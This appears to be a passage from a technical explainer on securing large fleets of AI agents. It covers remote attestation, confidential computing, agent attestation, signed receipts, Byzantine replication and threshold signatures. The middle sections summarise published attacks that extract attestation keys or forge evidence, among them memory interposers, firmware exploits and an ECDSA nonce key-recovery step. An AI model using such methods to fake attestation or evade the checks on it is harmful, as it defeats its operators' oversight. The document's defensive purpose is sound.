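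Even then, someone has to be able to change the rules in all three clusters. An attacker who takes over that person's account, or the system that distributes the changes, can reach all 600 agents. The owner can use the account rarely and keep it off ordinary machines, but can divide its power further only by requiring several people or machines to approve each change.

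## Second answer: release keys only to machines that prove what they run

Some service has to decide which machines may have a credential, however narrow the credential is. Many services decide by requiring another secret, as Hugging Face's private network did when it admitted the intruder's 181 sandboxes. Supporters of *attestation* want services to check what software a machine has loaded, using a signed statement rooted in the machine's hardware. A machine that can't produce an acceptable statement gets no keys, even if it is inside the company's network and has every password.

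A thief can copy passwords and tokens, but not a key that never leaves a chip. An intruder who replaces a machine's software also changes the machine's report of what it runs, because the measurement starts in hardware below that software. A workload identity from SPIRE doesn't give this protection by itself, because an intruder who controls the node's kernel can make a hostile program look like an approved one.

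### From measurement to key

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines standard roles for this process. The machine under examination is the *attester*. A *verifier* checks its statement, and a *relying party* uses the verifier's answer to decide what the machine may have. In the example of 600 agents, each worker would be an attester and the token-signing service would be the relying party. The service would release the identities of a worker's 50 agents only after the verifier approved that worker.

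When the worker starts, code in read-only memory computes a digest of the bootloader, the small program that loads the operating system, and only then runs it. The bootloader does the same for the kernel, and the kernel can do the same for the agent software. Each layer computes the next one's digest before running it, so altered code can't run early enough to hide the alteration.

The verifier then sends the worker a *nonce*, an unpredictable number used only once. The worker's security hardware signs the nonce and the measurements with its attestation key, which produces the *evidence*. An intruder can't replay evidence recorded earlier from a healthy machine, because it would contain the wrong nonce.

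Next, the verifier checks the signature using a certificate from the chip's manufacturer. The certificate shows that the key belongs to a genuine chip. The verifier also compares the measurements with *reference values*, the digests of software that the owner has approved, and can reject firmware with known flaws. If everything matches, the verifier signs a result for the token-signing service.

The token-signing service can now release the identities. In a careful design, the worker has created a new key pair in protected memory and included the public key in its evidence. The service encrypts the identities with that public key, so only the machine that produced the evidence can decrypt them. The same exchange can protect an AI model. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that ships devices with an encrypted model and releases the decryption key only to devices that pass the check.

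A worker can present the verifier's result to several services, like a passport. Alternatively, each service can send the worker's evidence to the verifier, like an employer requesting a background check. Reusing a result saves work, but the worker may have changed since the verifier issued it.

The verifier becomes a new target. An intruder who can add a reference value can get any software approved, and if the verifier goes down, workers that restart can't get their keys.

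### Memory that the host can't read

Measuring a machine does not hide its memory from someone who takes control of it later. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the machine's operator and operating system. Intel's SGX protects part of a single program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, called a *confidential VM*. The processor encrypts the VM's memory and controls access to it. The *hypervisor*, the software that runs virtual machines on a host, can still start and stop the VM but should not be able to read its memory.

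Running each agent in its own confidential VM could greatly reduce the damage from a captured host. Suppose a worker runs 50 agents this way, and an intruder breaks out of one VM and takes over the host. The intruder could switch off the other 49 agents and see when they send traffic, but could not read their memory unless the hardware protection failed. On an ordinary worker, the intruder could read the prompts and keys of all 50 agents.

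An agent's owner could also check that a gateway runs published code that doesn't alter replies, and send it nothing if the check fails.

Models usually run on GPUs, which need their own protection. According to Unmitigated Risk, a security practitioner's blog, NVIDIA's H100 arrived with a confidential mode in 2023. The GPU signs its own evidence, and the confidential VM checks it before sending the GPU any data. The two then encrypt the data that passes between them.

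The confidential mode slows models only modestly. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found that it slowed most typical requests to a language model by less than 7%. Most of the delay came from moving data between processor and GPU, so large models and long inputs, which spend more time computing, lost almost no speed. Several of the researchers work for Phala, which offers this kind of hosting. But *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result, with throughput on H100s falling by 4% to 8%. At that rate, a provider with 100 GPUs would need about four to nine more to serve the same load.

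### Apple's public log

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, in use since 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for the models on a user's own phone or computer. Apple publishes the measurement of every production version of the server software in a public log that nobody can edit unnoticed, and lets outside researchers inspect the software itself. A user's device encrypts a request only for servers that can prove they run software in the log (*Private Cloud Compute*, 2024).

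The log limits the verifier's power. If an intruder, or Apple itself, tried to run a version that copied users' requests, the devices would not send it anything until that version appeared in the log, where researchers could look for it. The log identifies the software that is running but doesn't establish that it is safe, so researchers might still miss a well-hidden flaw.

Apple also designed the servers so that they keep no user data after answering a request and administrators can't log in. A relay run by another company hides each user's network address, so an attacker who captured one server couldn't easily steer a particular person's requests to it. These measures suit a service that keeps nothing between requests, but they would be harder to apply to an agent that works for hours, keeps memories and holds credentials for other services.

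Google announced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025, and Meta has one called Private Processing, which uses TEEs to provide AI features for WhatsApp. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports a weakness that affects Meta's system. An attacker can relay evidence from a genuine server, so that a client checks that evidence but encrypts its data for a hostile server. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying evidence to a connection, and none prevented this. Rejecting unknown chips wouldn't help, because the evidence comes from an approved machine.

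### An altered worker and an exploited one

Suppose an intruder adds code to one worker's software image to copy every identity the worker receives, then restarts the worker. The new image has a different digest, so the verifier finds no matching reference value and the token-signing service withholds the 50 identities. The intruder can't replace the digest in the evidence with the approved one without invalidating the signature. The worker could get its identities again if the intruder restored the approved image, but that would remove the added code.

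Suppose another worker starts at nine o'clock with the approved image and receives its identities. At ten, an intruder exploits a flaw in the program that opens uploaded files, as happened at Hugging Face, and runs code in the worker's memory. At eleven, the verifier sends a new nonce. The hardware signs it together with the measurements from nine o'clock, which still match the approved image, so the worker passes and receives fresh identities, which the intruder can use.

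The nonce shows only that the signature is new. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that a machine may sign measurements it collected much earlier, and that its state may change immediately after it produces evidence. A confidential VM doesn't solve this problem, because the intruder is inside it.

Some systems also measure software while it runs. This is difficult on a worker whose agents write and run new scripts, because nobody can list the scripts' digests in advance. An image may also already contain hostile code when it is approved. If a company had built its gateway image with the poisoned release of LiteLLM and approved that image, every gateway running the image would have passed the check.

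Attestation still helps after such a break-in. If the worker always starts from an approved image, a restart removes whatever the intruder added, although the intruder can exploit the same flaw again. Once the owner has a repaired image, they can delete the old one from the reference values. Workers still running the old image then can't get new identities, and their existing identities soon expire. This works even if the owner doesn't know which workers the intruder captured.

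### Attacks through the memory wires

A processor with encrypted memory still sends the encrypted data to memory chips over wires on the motherboard. An attacker with physical access can insert a small circuit board called an *interposer* between a memory module and its socket, and use it to watch or change the data passing through.

In autumn 2025, researchers published two such attacks on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, puts the cost of the interposers at $50 to $1,000. In Battering RAM, the interposer redirects memory addresses, which let the researchers read and write data that SGX should have protected. In WireTap, the interposer only observes memory traffic. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the researchers extracted a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes.

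WireTap works because the encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text. An attacker who controls the operating system can make the processor store known values, then record the scrambled versions to build a dictionary that matches each one to its original value.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to DDR5, the memory in current servers, using second-hand equipment, tweezers and simple soldering irons. The setup cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. The attack targeted a key that Intel's processors use to certify their attestation keys.

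Each signature with such a key depends on a secret random number *k*. The signing program processes *k* a few bits at a time and uses each group of bits to look up an entry in a table. The researchers built a dictionary of the table's scrambled entries, watched which ones the program read and so recovered *k*. The signature satisfies the equation *s* = *k*⁻¹(*z* + *rd*) mod *n*, where *d* is the private key, *z* is the digest of the signed message, *r* and *s* make up the signature, and *n* is a public constant. Anyone who knows *k* can therefore calculate *d* = *r*⁻¹(*sk* − *z*) mod *n*. The attack needed only one signature and worked on a machine that had all its security updates.

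TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system. An account quoted in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) puts the time needed on site at three minutes, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts it at 15.

De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, built an interposer for $159 that changes what DDR5 memory stores. It makes the memory module discard a write without alerting the processor. The old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly, since the processor can't tell whether encrypted data is current. (Chuang and colleagues explain that protected memory on earlier chips was limited to 512 megabytes, and that manufacturers weakened the encryption to raise the limit to a terabyte.)

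On Intel TDX, trusted firmware clears each new table that records where a VM's memory is. DDRop drops the writes that clear the table, so entries the attacker prepared earlier remain and give the attacker's own VM access to all of memory. The attacker can then replace that VM's measurement with one from an approved image, and Intel's genuine firmware will sign the false measurement when the verifier requests it. Installing the board takes minutes, and the attacker does the rest through software.

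### Attacks through software alone

An intruder who broke in over the internet couldn't insert a circuit board, but three attacks published in 2026 need no physical access. All three target AMD's SEV-SNP and assume that the attacker controls the host, which SEV-SNP is designed to withstand.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, attacked Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. The chip's security processor starts from code built permanently into the chip, and in 2021 AMD had briefly acknowledged a flaw in how this code decrypts firmware. Shen and Qin exploited the flaw to load and run their own firmware. AMD had blocked firmware from reading the chip's most sensitive secrets but had not properly blocked it from writing to where they are stored, which let Shen and Qin extract the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys.

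*Mior* (2026) describes an attack on the table that records which VM owns each page of memory. The security processor fills in this table when the machine starts. The researchers redirected its writes to a graphics card they controlled, so start-up finished normally but part of the real table stayed empty. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), they could then read and change a VM's memory, and succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. They also copied a harmless VM's measurement into a malicious VM, so the malicious VM's evidence described the harmless image. The attack requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine. The researchers tested it on one recent processor and think two earlier generations may also be vulnerable.

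An attacker needs only control of the hypervisor to carry out Skyfall. According to *SKYFALL*, the processor leaves protected data in its cache, and the attacker can read that data through a flaw in how the cache guesses where data is stored. The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key from a test VM that they had modified to pause at the right moment. They think a real attacker could reach the same point by stepping through the VM's instructions.

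| Attack | Access | Cost of parts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical, DDR4 memory | From about $50 | Reads and changes memory protected by SGX |
| WireTap (2025) | Physical, DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Extracts an SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical, DDR5 memory, plus the operating system | Under $1,000 | Extracts the key behind Intel's attestation, and signing keys from an AMD confidential VM |
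| Shen and Qin's attack (2026) | Host software and firmware | None | Extracts the secret behind an AMD Milan chip's attestation keys |
| DDRop (2026) | Brief physical access, DDR5 memory, plus the host's software | $159 | Gets false evidence signed on Intel TDX |
| Mior (2026) | Hypervisor, BIOS and a device such as a graphics card | None if the server already has one | Reads and changes AMD confidential VMs, forges evidence |
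| Skyfall (2026) | Hypervisor | None | Reads data from AMD confidential VMs |

### What the manufacturers replied

Intel (2025) did not register the DDR4 attacks as vulnerabilities, saying that its memory encryption had never promised full protection from someone with physical access. It kept to this position in its *TEE.fail* (2025). Chuang and colleagues report that AMD also treats such attacks as out of scope, and that Intel told them it can't change the encryption in existing processors with an update.

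Intel recommended a stricter integrity mode against attacks like Battering RAM, but it helps only partly against DDRop. It prevents an attacker from switching another customer's VM into debug mode, though not from forging the measurement of their own VM.

AMD treated the software attacks as flaws to fix. It released updates for Mior and Skyfall dated 12 August, and planned to give server makers the remaining firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December. Owners then have to get the update from their server's manufacturer. AMD also acknowledged the first part of Shen and Qin's attack and published a security notice.

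The manufacturers' position on physical attacks is reasonable for a company that keeps its servers in a guarded building and mainly fears attacks over the internet. It is less helpful to someone who uses a TEE to keep data from the people who run that building. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that technicians, contractors and people who handle servers in transit could install an interposer.

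### Why one leaked key matters everywhere

An attacker can buy a server, open it and extract its attestation key without going near the company's building. In the example, the attacker could then start a hostile program on any computer and claim that it is a new worker. When the verifier sends a nonce, the attacker uses the stolen key to sign it together with the digest of the approved image. The signature is valid, and Intel's certificate shows that the key came from a genuine chip. If the verifier accepts any genuine chip, the token-signing service gives the false worker its agents' identities.

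The hostile program doesn't need to run in a TEE, or even on an Intel processor. Once Chuang and colleagues had the key, they could sign false evidence on any computer. They also passed NVIDIA's check while running AI software without any of the protection, by presenting GPU evidence from someone else's machine as their own.

The owner can prevent this by accepting only chips that they have listed. Birkholz and colleagues recommend this where physical possession matters, because a manufacturer's certificate shows that a chip is genuine but not who owns it. In the example, the verifier would hold a list of the 12 workers' chips. The attacker would then have to extract a key from one of those 12, so the locks on the company's building would again help prevent the attack.

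Such a list is easy to keep for 12 machines the company owns. It is harder in a public cloud, where a VM may start on any of thousands of servers and the provider has to vouch for them. Apple issues a certificate for each of its own servers after staff from several teams and an outside observer have checked the hardware.

### How far revocation helps

If a manufacturer learns that one chip's key has leaked, it can revoke that chip's certificate. This stops the thief only at verifiers that check for revoked certificates, and only until the thief extracts a key from another machine. A thief may go unnoticed for a long time, because evidence signed with a stolen key looks the same as genuine evidence, and signing it leaves no trace on the machine the key came from.

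When the flaw is in firmware, the manufacturer instead repairs the firmware, and verifiers stop accepting the old version. This works only if a thief who steals a key through the old version cannot use it to claim to be running the new one. AMD prevents this with a chain of digests.

In simplified form, the chip starts with a secret and repeatedly replaces it with its digest. Firmware version 10 receives the value after 245 rounds, and version 20 the value after 235. Someone who steals version 10's value can compute version 9's by taking the digest once more, but would have to reverse the digest ten times to get version 20's, which nobody knows how to do. An intruder who breaks version 10 therefore can't sign as version 20.

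Shen and Qin extracted the secret at the start of the chain, so they can calculate the chip's key for every firmware version, including those AMD hasn't released yet. A firmware update can't fix a chip whose secret has leaked, so the owner has to stop accepting that chip. If the owner can't tell which Milan chips have leaked, the safest choice is to stop accepting that generation of processors. A secret from somebody else's chip is useless against an owner who accepts only individually listed chips.

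### Checking the agent as well as the machine

A machine that loads approved software can still run an agent with the wrong model or instructions if it loads these after the measurements are taken. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) extends attestation to the agent. The prototype compares the agent's model, certain tools and a digest of its system prompt with approved values before the model runs. It also checks the caller's identity and certificate, applies rules to each tool call and keeps a signed log.

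Nguyen and Husain simulated eight organisations with five agents each, and tested 14 attacks on two of them. They tried each attack in five wordings on five models, three times each. The share of attacks stopped rose from 43% without the checks to 84% with all of them. Some of the figures behind these totals are inferred from how the checks work. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often as before, and the checks took about 174 microseconds per request, far less than a call to a model takes.

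The attestation checks stopped every attempt to replace the agent's model, a tool or the system prompt. Without any checks, nothing stopped a replaced model, because the new model still did the agent's job. To detect the replacement, the caller would have had to notice a difference in the answers or recompute some of them. Attestation did not stop prompt injection, because hostile text in a document doesn't change the agent's approved configuration.

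These results depend on an honest host. The monitor shares a process with the agent it checks, and the host reports the measurements. An intruder who controlled a worker could change the prompts of all 50 agents and have the monitor report the approved digests. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge this and suggest moving the checks into secure hardware, which the prototype does not use. As built, the prototype protects against a mistaken update or a tampered tool, but not against a captured worker. The simulation also checked only the agent that first received a request, not the agents it passed the work to.

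### Records signed by the receiving service

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) assumes that the attacker controls both the agent and the machine it runs on. The attacker can then rewrite any log the machine keeps, so the paper's protocol, Sello, has the services that the agent calls keep the record instead.

Suppose an intruder on a worker uses an agent's token to read customer records. The database service writes a receipt containing the kind of action, the time, the outcome, and digests of the request and the reply. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, signs it, and publishes it in a public log. The owner later searches the log for receipts that match the agent's token. The intruder can't forge or alter a receipt without the service's signing key, and can't have receipts encrypted for somebody else because the signed token includes the owner's public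 key.

Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time in Figuera's tests, and checking one took about 0.28. These figures leave out the time to send a receipt to a real public log.

Sello assumes that the services' signing keys and the owner's decryption key are safe, and that at least one of the services the agent calls is honest. A service that cooperates with the intruder can sign a false receipt. If someone steals a service's key, the owner can reject receipts that entered the log after the key was revoked. The entry time comes from the log's own clock, so the thief can't avoid rejection by backdating a receipt.

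An intruder who only reads the worker's memory, or sends data to their own server, produces no receipts. The company that runs the log or its search index could also leave out some matching receipts. The owner would see only valid receipts and not know that others were missing. Figuera suggests publishing each receipt in several independent logs or downloading a whole log to search it.

A receipt also doesn't prevent the action it records, and it shows which agent's token was used but not who used it. An owner who found that an agent had read 10,000 customer records would still have to work out whether the agent was doing its job, had followed planted instructions or was running on a captured worker. Figuera reports that no service has adopted Sello, so the question is theoretical for now. Services would have to do the work of issuing receipts, while the agents' owners would get most of the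 benefit.

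## Third answer: replicate decisions and split keys

Narrow credentials and attestation both leave great power in a few nodes, such as the token-signing service and the registry in the example of 600 agents. The company can remove this power by requiring several nodes to agree on each decision and sign each token together. An attacker who controls at most *f* of these nodes then can't change the outcome.

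Like narrow credentials, this defense works even if nobody has noticed the intruder, and no matter how the intruder got in. It also works where attestation fails, because the other machines still outvote a captured machine that passes every check.

### Why three nodes can't outvote one liar

Lamport and colleagues showed in 1982 that three nodes are too few for a majority vote if the nodes have to learn the facts from one another. In their example, a commander has two lieutenants, and one of the three is a traitor. If the commander orders the first lieutenant to attack and the second lieutenant says he was told to retreat, the first can't tell who is lying. The first lieutenant has to attack anyway, because the commander may be loyal, and loyal lieutenants must obey a loyal commander.

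Suppose the commander is the traitor and orders the first lieutenant to attack and the second to retreat. The first still has to obey and, by the same reasoning, so does the second. The two loyal lieutenants then do opposite things, which the rules were supposed to prevent.

The result extends to larger groups. If some method let 3*f* generals cope with *f* traitors, three generals could each simulate *f* of them and so cope with one traitor, which contradicts the result for three. Coping with *f* traitors therefore takes at least 3*f* + 1 generals. Lamport and colleagues proved that agreeing on an approximate time of attack is just as hard.

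Four generals can cope with one traitor. The commander sends an order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what it received, and each follows the majority of the three values it now has. If one lieutenant lies, the other two each have two true copies and one false one. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal and exchange the same three values, so they reach the same result. (If there is no majority, they retreat.)

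### What a slow network changes

Signatures make the problem easier if messages always arrive on time. If a commander signs both "attack" and "retreat", the lieutenants can detect the treachery by comparing orders, so three generals can tolerate one traitor. But this method works only if a general can tell when a message is missing. On the internet, a machine that hasn't replied may be honest but slow, and an attacker can make it slower by flooding it with traffic.

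If delays have no limit, no method can guarantee a decision when even one node may crash. In *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer studied a more realistic network, in which messages may be late for a while but eventually arrive on time. They proved that surviving *f* crash faults takes 2*f* + 1 nodes and surviving *f* Byzantine faults takes 3*f* + 1, even with signatures.

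Both numbers follow from how much groups of replicas must overlap. If *f* of *n* replicas may never answer, a service has to act after *n* − *f* answers, or it could wait forever. Any two groups of *n* − *f* replicas share at least *n* − 2*f* members. When replicas fail only by crashing, one shared member is enough to carry information from the first group to the second, so *n* must be at least 2*f* + 1. When replicas may send false messages, up to *f* of the shared members may do so, so the groups must share at least *f* + 1 members and *n* must be at least 3*f* + 1.

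With 3*f* + 1 replicas, a decision counts only when a *quorum* of 2*f* + 1 of them agree. Any two quorums share at least 2(2*f* + 1) − (3*f* + 1) = *f* + 1 replicas, at least one of which is honest.

Suppose a registry has only three replicas, A, B and C, and an attacker controls B. An owner revokes an agent. A and B acknowledge the revocation, but C hasn't received it yet. Later, A is slow to respond when a service queries the registry about the agent, so the service relies on B and C. B withholds the revocation and C still hasn't received it, so the service lets the agent in. Signing the revocation would not have helped, because B didn't forge anything.

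With four replicas, at least three must record the revocation and at least three must take part in any later decision, so every later decision includes at least one honest replica that knows of the revocation.

### One request with a lying replica

The replicas also have to handle requests in the same order. If one replica revokes an agent before processing a request to contact it, and another revokes it afterwards, they will give different answers even though both are honest. Castro and Liskov's method, usually called PBFT, solves this by numbering every request. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery*, their longer account from 2002, sets out the steps.

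One replica, the *primary*, assigns the numbers, and the others check them. The example registry has four replicas, R0 to R3, which is enough for *f* = 1. Suppose R0 is the primary and an attacker controls R3.

An owner sends all four replicas a request to revoke an agent. R0 assigns number 58 to the request and sends the other replicas that number with a digest of the request. R1 and R2 check that R0 has not already given them a different request under the same number, then tell every other replica that they accept. R3 tells R1 that it accepts, but tells R2 that number 58 belongs to another request. R3's lie has no effect because R0, R1 and R2 agree, and three replicas are a quorum.

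Each honest replica now sends the others a message confirming that it has seen a quorum agree. Once it has three such messages, counting its own, and has finished all lower-numbered requests, it revokes the agent and reports this to the owner. R3 instead replies that no such agent exists. The owner accepts an answer only when *f* + 1 replicas, here two, send it. At least one of those two must be honest, so R3 can't get its answer accepted alone.

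A captured primary is more dangerous, but it still can't make the honest replicas accept different requests under the same number. Suppose the attacker controls R0 instead, and R0 assigns number 58 to the revocation in its message to R1 but to a contact request in its messages to R2 and R3. R0, R2 and R3 can form a quorum for the contact request. Only R0 and R1 can support the revocation, which is too few for a quorum, so it can't also become number 58.

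R0 could also leave the revocation unnumbered. But the other replicas received the order directly from the owner, and each starts a timer. When the timers run out, they move to the next primary in a fixed rotation. At least two replicas have to request the change, so one captured replica can't keep forcing new primaries.

The second round of messages protects finished work when the primary changes. A replica carries out an order only after a quorum has recorded that the order was agreed. The new primary collects records from a quorum, which includes at least one honest replica with a record of the order, so the order keeps its number. An attacker who delays messages could stop the registry from answering for a while but couldn't make it give a false answer.

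Replication adds network traffic. To process one request, four replicas exchange 24 messages and seven exchange 84, although handling requests in batches reduces the number per request. Castro and Liskov found in 1999 that a file service replicated this way was only 3% slower than an ordinary one. Their later tests, with four and seven replicas, ranged from 2% faster to 24% slower than ordinary file services. The slowdown depends heavily on the service. An agent registry built by Laws and colleagues kept only about 1% of its throughput for the most common requests when replicated.

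### What replication does for an agent registry

Laws and colleagues replicated both the database and the program that enforces contact policies in SAGA, the registry design described earlier. This prevents five of the six classes of attack they identified, including falsely acknowledging a revocation and permitting forbidden contacts. It does not prevent the sixth, copying private data.

A company could use existing software for the database, but it would have to adapt the policy program itself. Laws and colleagues warn that Byzantine protocols are notoriously hard to program correctly, and that programming mistakes have caused the kind of vulnerability the protocols are meant to prevent.

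Replicas also carry out valid requests that are harmful. An intruder on a worker with 50 agents can use those agents' identities to ask the registry for contact details, and all four honest replicas will agree to provide them. Castro and Liskov recommend strict access rules for this reason. Their method guarantees that a hostile client can't get around the rules or make honest replicas disagree, but it can't detect that a credential has been stolen.

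The company also has to protect the counting of answers and the list of replicas. In PBFT, each replica answers the client directly, and the client counts the answers. If the company put one server in front of the replicas to count the answers and report the winner, an intruder on that server could report any result. An attacker who could add replicas to the list as easily as the Hugging Face intruder added machines to a private network would soon have a quorum.

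### Dividing a secret into shares

Copying the token-signing service onto four machines in the same way would make things worse, because each machine would hold the whole signing key. In *How to Share a Secret*, Shamir (1979) noted that a key kept in one place is easily lost, but each extra copy gives a thief another chance to steal it. His solution is to divide the key into *n* shares so that any *k* of them can reconstruct it, while *k* − 1 reveal nothing about it.

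When *k* is 2, the method uses a straight line, because two points determine a line while infinitely many lines pass through one point. For example, the secret might be 7, with arithmetic that goes from 10 back to 0, as a clock goes from 12 back to 1. The owner picks a random slope, say 3, and gives node *x* the value 7 + 3*x*. Nodes 1 to 4 receive 10, 2, 5 and 8.

The secret is the line's value at 0. Because 2 is halfway between 0 and 4, nodes 2 and 4 can recover the secret by doubling the first share and subtracting the second. This gives 2 × 2 − 8 = −4, which is 7 in this arithmetic. A thief who has only node 2's share learns nothing about the secret from it. For each of the 11 possible secrets, exactly one line passes through both that value at 0 and the stolen share, and all 11 lines are equally likely. For larger *k*, the line becomes a curve that takes *k* points to determine. For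 a real key, the arithmetic wraps around at a number with dozens of digits.

Shamir's example is a company that wants three executives to approve each cheque. Each executive has a card with one share, and a signing machine combines any three shares into the company's key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. A senior person can hold more than one share. A president with three could sign alone, and a vice-president with two would need only one other executive.

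### Signing without assembling the key

In Shamir's scheme, an intruder who controls the machine that signs can copy the key while it is whole. With a *threshold signature*, the nodes never put the key together. *Crossroads* (2026), a design for moving digital assets between blockchains, describes a scheme in which each node uses its share to produce a partial signature on the message, and a combiner joins *k* partial signatures into a complete one that anyone can check with a single public key. The nodes can also generate their shares jointly, so that no machine ever has the whole key.

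The four shares above show why this works. Suppose signing means multiplying the message by the secret, and the message is 3. Node 2 calculates 3 × 2 = 6, and node 4 calculates 3 × 8 = 24, which is 2 in this arithmetic. Combining these as before gives 2 × 6 − 2 = 10. The whole key would have given the same signature, since 3 × 7 = 21, which is also 10. This toy version is insecure because anyone could divide the signature by the message to get the key. Some real schemes follow the same pattern with an operation that nobody knows how to reverse.

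If the company splits its token-signing key among four machines and requires two of them for each signature, an intruder on one machine can't issue a token alone. The result looks like an ordinary signature, so the services that receive tokens don't have to change. They also don't have to count votes, because a valid token proves that at least two machines took part. If the attacker controls only one, an honest machine must have agreed.

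That agreement is useful only if each machine checks the request itself. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) points out that locking a key in secure hardware doesn't stop an attacker who persuades an agent to request a signature. Splitting the key has the same limitation. If all four machines sign whatever the orchestrator sends them, an intruder on the orchestrator can get any token without stealing a share. In the example, each signing machine could require two registry replicas to confirm that the agent exists and that its owner hasn't revoked it.

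### Refreshing the shares

An attacker with enough time might capture one machine this year and another next year, then combine the shares. *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) describes how to prevent this by regularly replacing the shares without changing the secret.

Each node picks a random line whose value at 0 is 0 and sends every other node the line's encrypted value at that node's point. Each node adds the values it receives to its share and then deletes the old share. The secret is the value at 0, so it stays the same because every added line is 0 there. In the table, the four nodes' lines add up to 5*x*.

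| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old share | 10 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Amount added | 5 | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| New share | 4 | 1 | 9 | 6 |

The new shares of nodes 2 and 4 still give the secret, since 2 × 1 − 6 = −4, or 7. A thief who combines node 2's old share with node 4's new one gets the wrong number, since 2 × 2 − 6 = −2, or 9. A captured node could send inconsistent values to spoil the other nodes' shares, so the full method lets each node check what it receives against published numbers that don't reveal the shares.

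An attacker now has to capture enough nodes within one period. Herzberg and colleagues give the example of a secret that has to last five years. If the nodes refresh their shares every week, the attacker has one week instead of five years. A week may be too long against current attackers, since the Hugging Face intruder's recorded actions all took place within five days. Old shares left in backups would also undo the benefit.

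Refreshing doesn't remove an intruder who is still on a node, because the intruder receives the new share. Castro and Liskov therefore combine new keys with regular restarts. A timer that the intruder can't reach restarts each replica from clean code, even if nobody suspects that the replica is compromised. The service can then survive any number of captures over its lifetime, provided the attacker controls fewer than a third of the replicas within any one short period, which can be a few minutes. Each replica also needs a security chip that keeps its private key from the intruder.

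### Payments first, agent identities later

Most systems that split keys for AI agents in 2026 handle payments, probably because a thief with a payment key can empty an account in one irreversible transfer.

*Guardian* describes a cryptocurrency wallet whose key is split into three shares, held by the agent, a policy service and a person. Any two can sign. For ordinary payments the agent signs with the policy service, which checks its rules before signing. The other two pairs include the person and are for manual overrides and emergencies. An intruder on the agent's worker would get one share and could make only payments that the rules allow. Signing took about 1.1 seconds in a test on one computer, which is acceptable for a payment but slow for a service that issues tokens to 600 agents.

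Cobo (2026), a company that safeguards digital assets, launched a commercial wallet for agents in April that splits signing power between the user and Cobo. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes Lit Protocol, in which a network of independent nodes signs for an agent only if a condition set in advance is true. This avoids dependence on one company, but enough nodes have to be online and have a reason to take part. Google has previewed a key-splitting service for banks and aims to launch it in 2027 (Chowdhary, 2026, *Google Previews Multi-Party Compute Bank Custody System*).

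Key splitting is less advanced for the credentials that agents use to identify themselves. The first version of *HDP* (2026), a protocol for recording which person authorised an agent's actions, signs every step with a single key. An intruder with that key could forge a whole chain of approvals. Threshold signatures, planned for a later version, would let several people authorise an action together.

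A simpler arrangement gives each approver a complete key and requires several signatures. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested this for decisions about AI agents, with three approvers. In one test, the attacker had one approver's key and forged a second signature. In another, the attacker tried to get the same key counted twice. The system rejected all 1,000 attempts of each kind. These tests confirm that the program counts signatures correctly, but they don't measure how hard it is to steal a second key.

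Standards are also at an early stage. In January 2026, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited cryptographers to submit methods for public study. By October, NIST had published 60 preliminary proposals, including threshold versions of widely used signature methods and of methods designed to resist quantum computers. It had not yet set deadlines for full submissions. A company can use existing threshold software but must choose among many designs.

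### The odds with independent nodes

Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of capturing each node, independently of the others. The chance of capturing none of four nodes is 0.95⁴, or 81.5%. The chance of capturing exactly one is 4 × 0.05 × 0.95³, or 17.1%. The remaining 1.4% is the chance of capturing two or more, and two captured nodes are enough to give a client two matching false answers. The table extends the calculation to larger groups.

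| Nodes | Captures the group can survive | Chance that the attacker captures more than that | Chance that the attacker captures at least one node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 1 | 1.4% | 18.5% |
| 7 | 2 | 0.38% | 30.2% |
| 10 | 3 | 0.10% | 40.1% |

Moving from one node to four makes a false decision between three and four times less likely, and moving to seven makes it about 13 times less likely. This works only if the nodes are fairly secure. If each node had more than about a 23% chance of being captured, an attacker would be more likely to capture two of four nodes than to capture a single machine. A password or flaw shared by all the nodes would also remove most of the benefit.

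### The price in secrecy

The last column of the table is the chance of a leak when every node holds a full copy of the data. Keeping the registry on four nodes instead of one raises this chance from 5% to 18.5%. If a signing key is split into four shares, any two of which reveal it, the chance of a leak is only 1.4%, because the thief has to capture two nodes.

Requiring three of the four shares would further reduce the risk of theft, to about 0.05%. But an attacker who captured two nodes, which has a probability of 1.4%, could then stop all signing by withholding their shares. When any two shares are enough, the attacker has to capture three nodes to stop signing, and the probability of that is about 0.05%. The company has to decide whether forged tokens or a halt in signing would be worse. With five nodes and a threshold of three, it could survive either the theft or the loss of any two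 shares.

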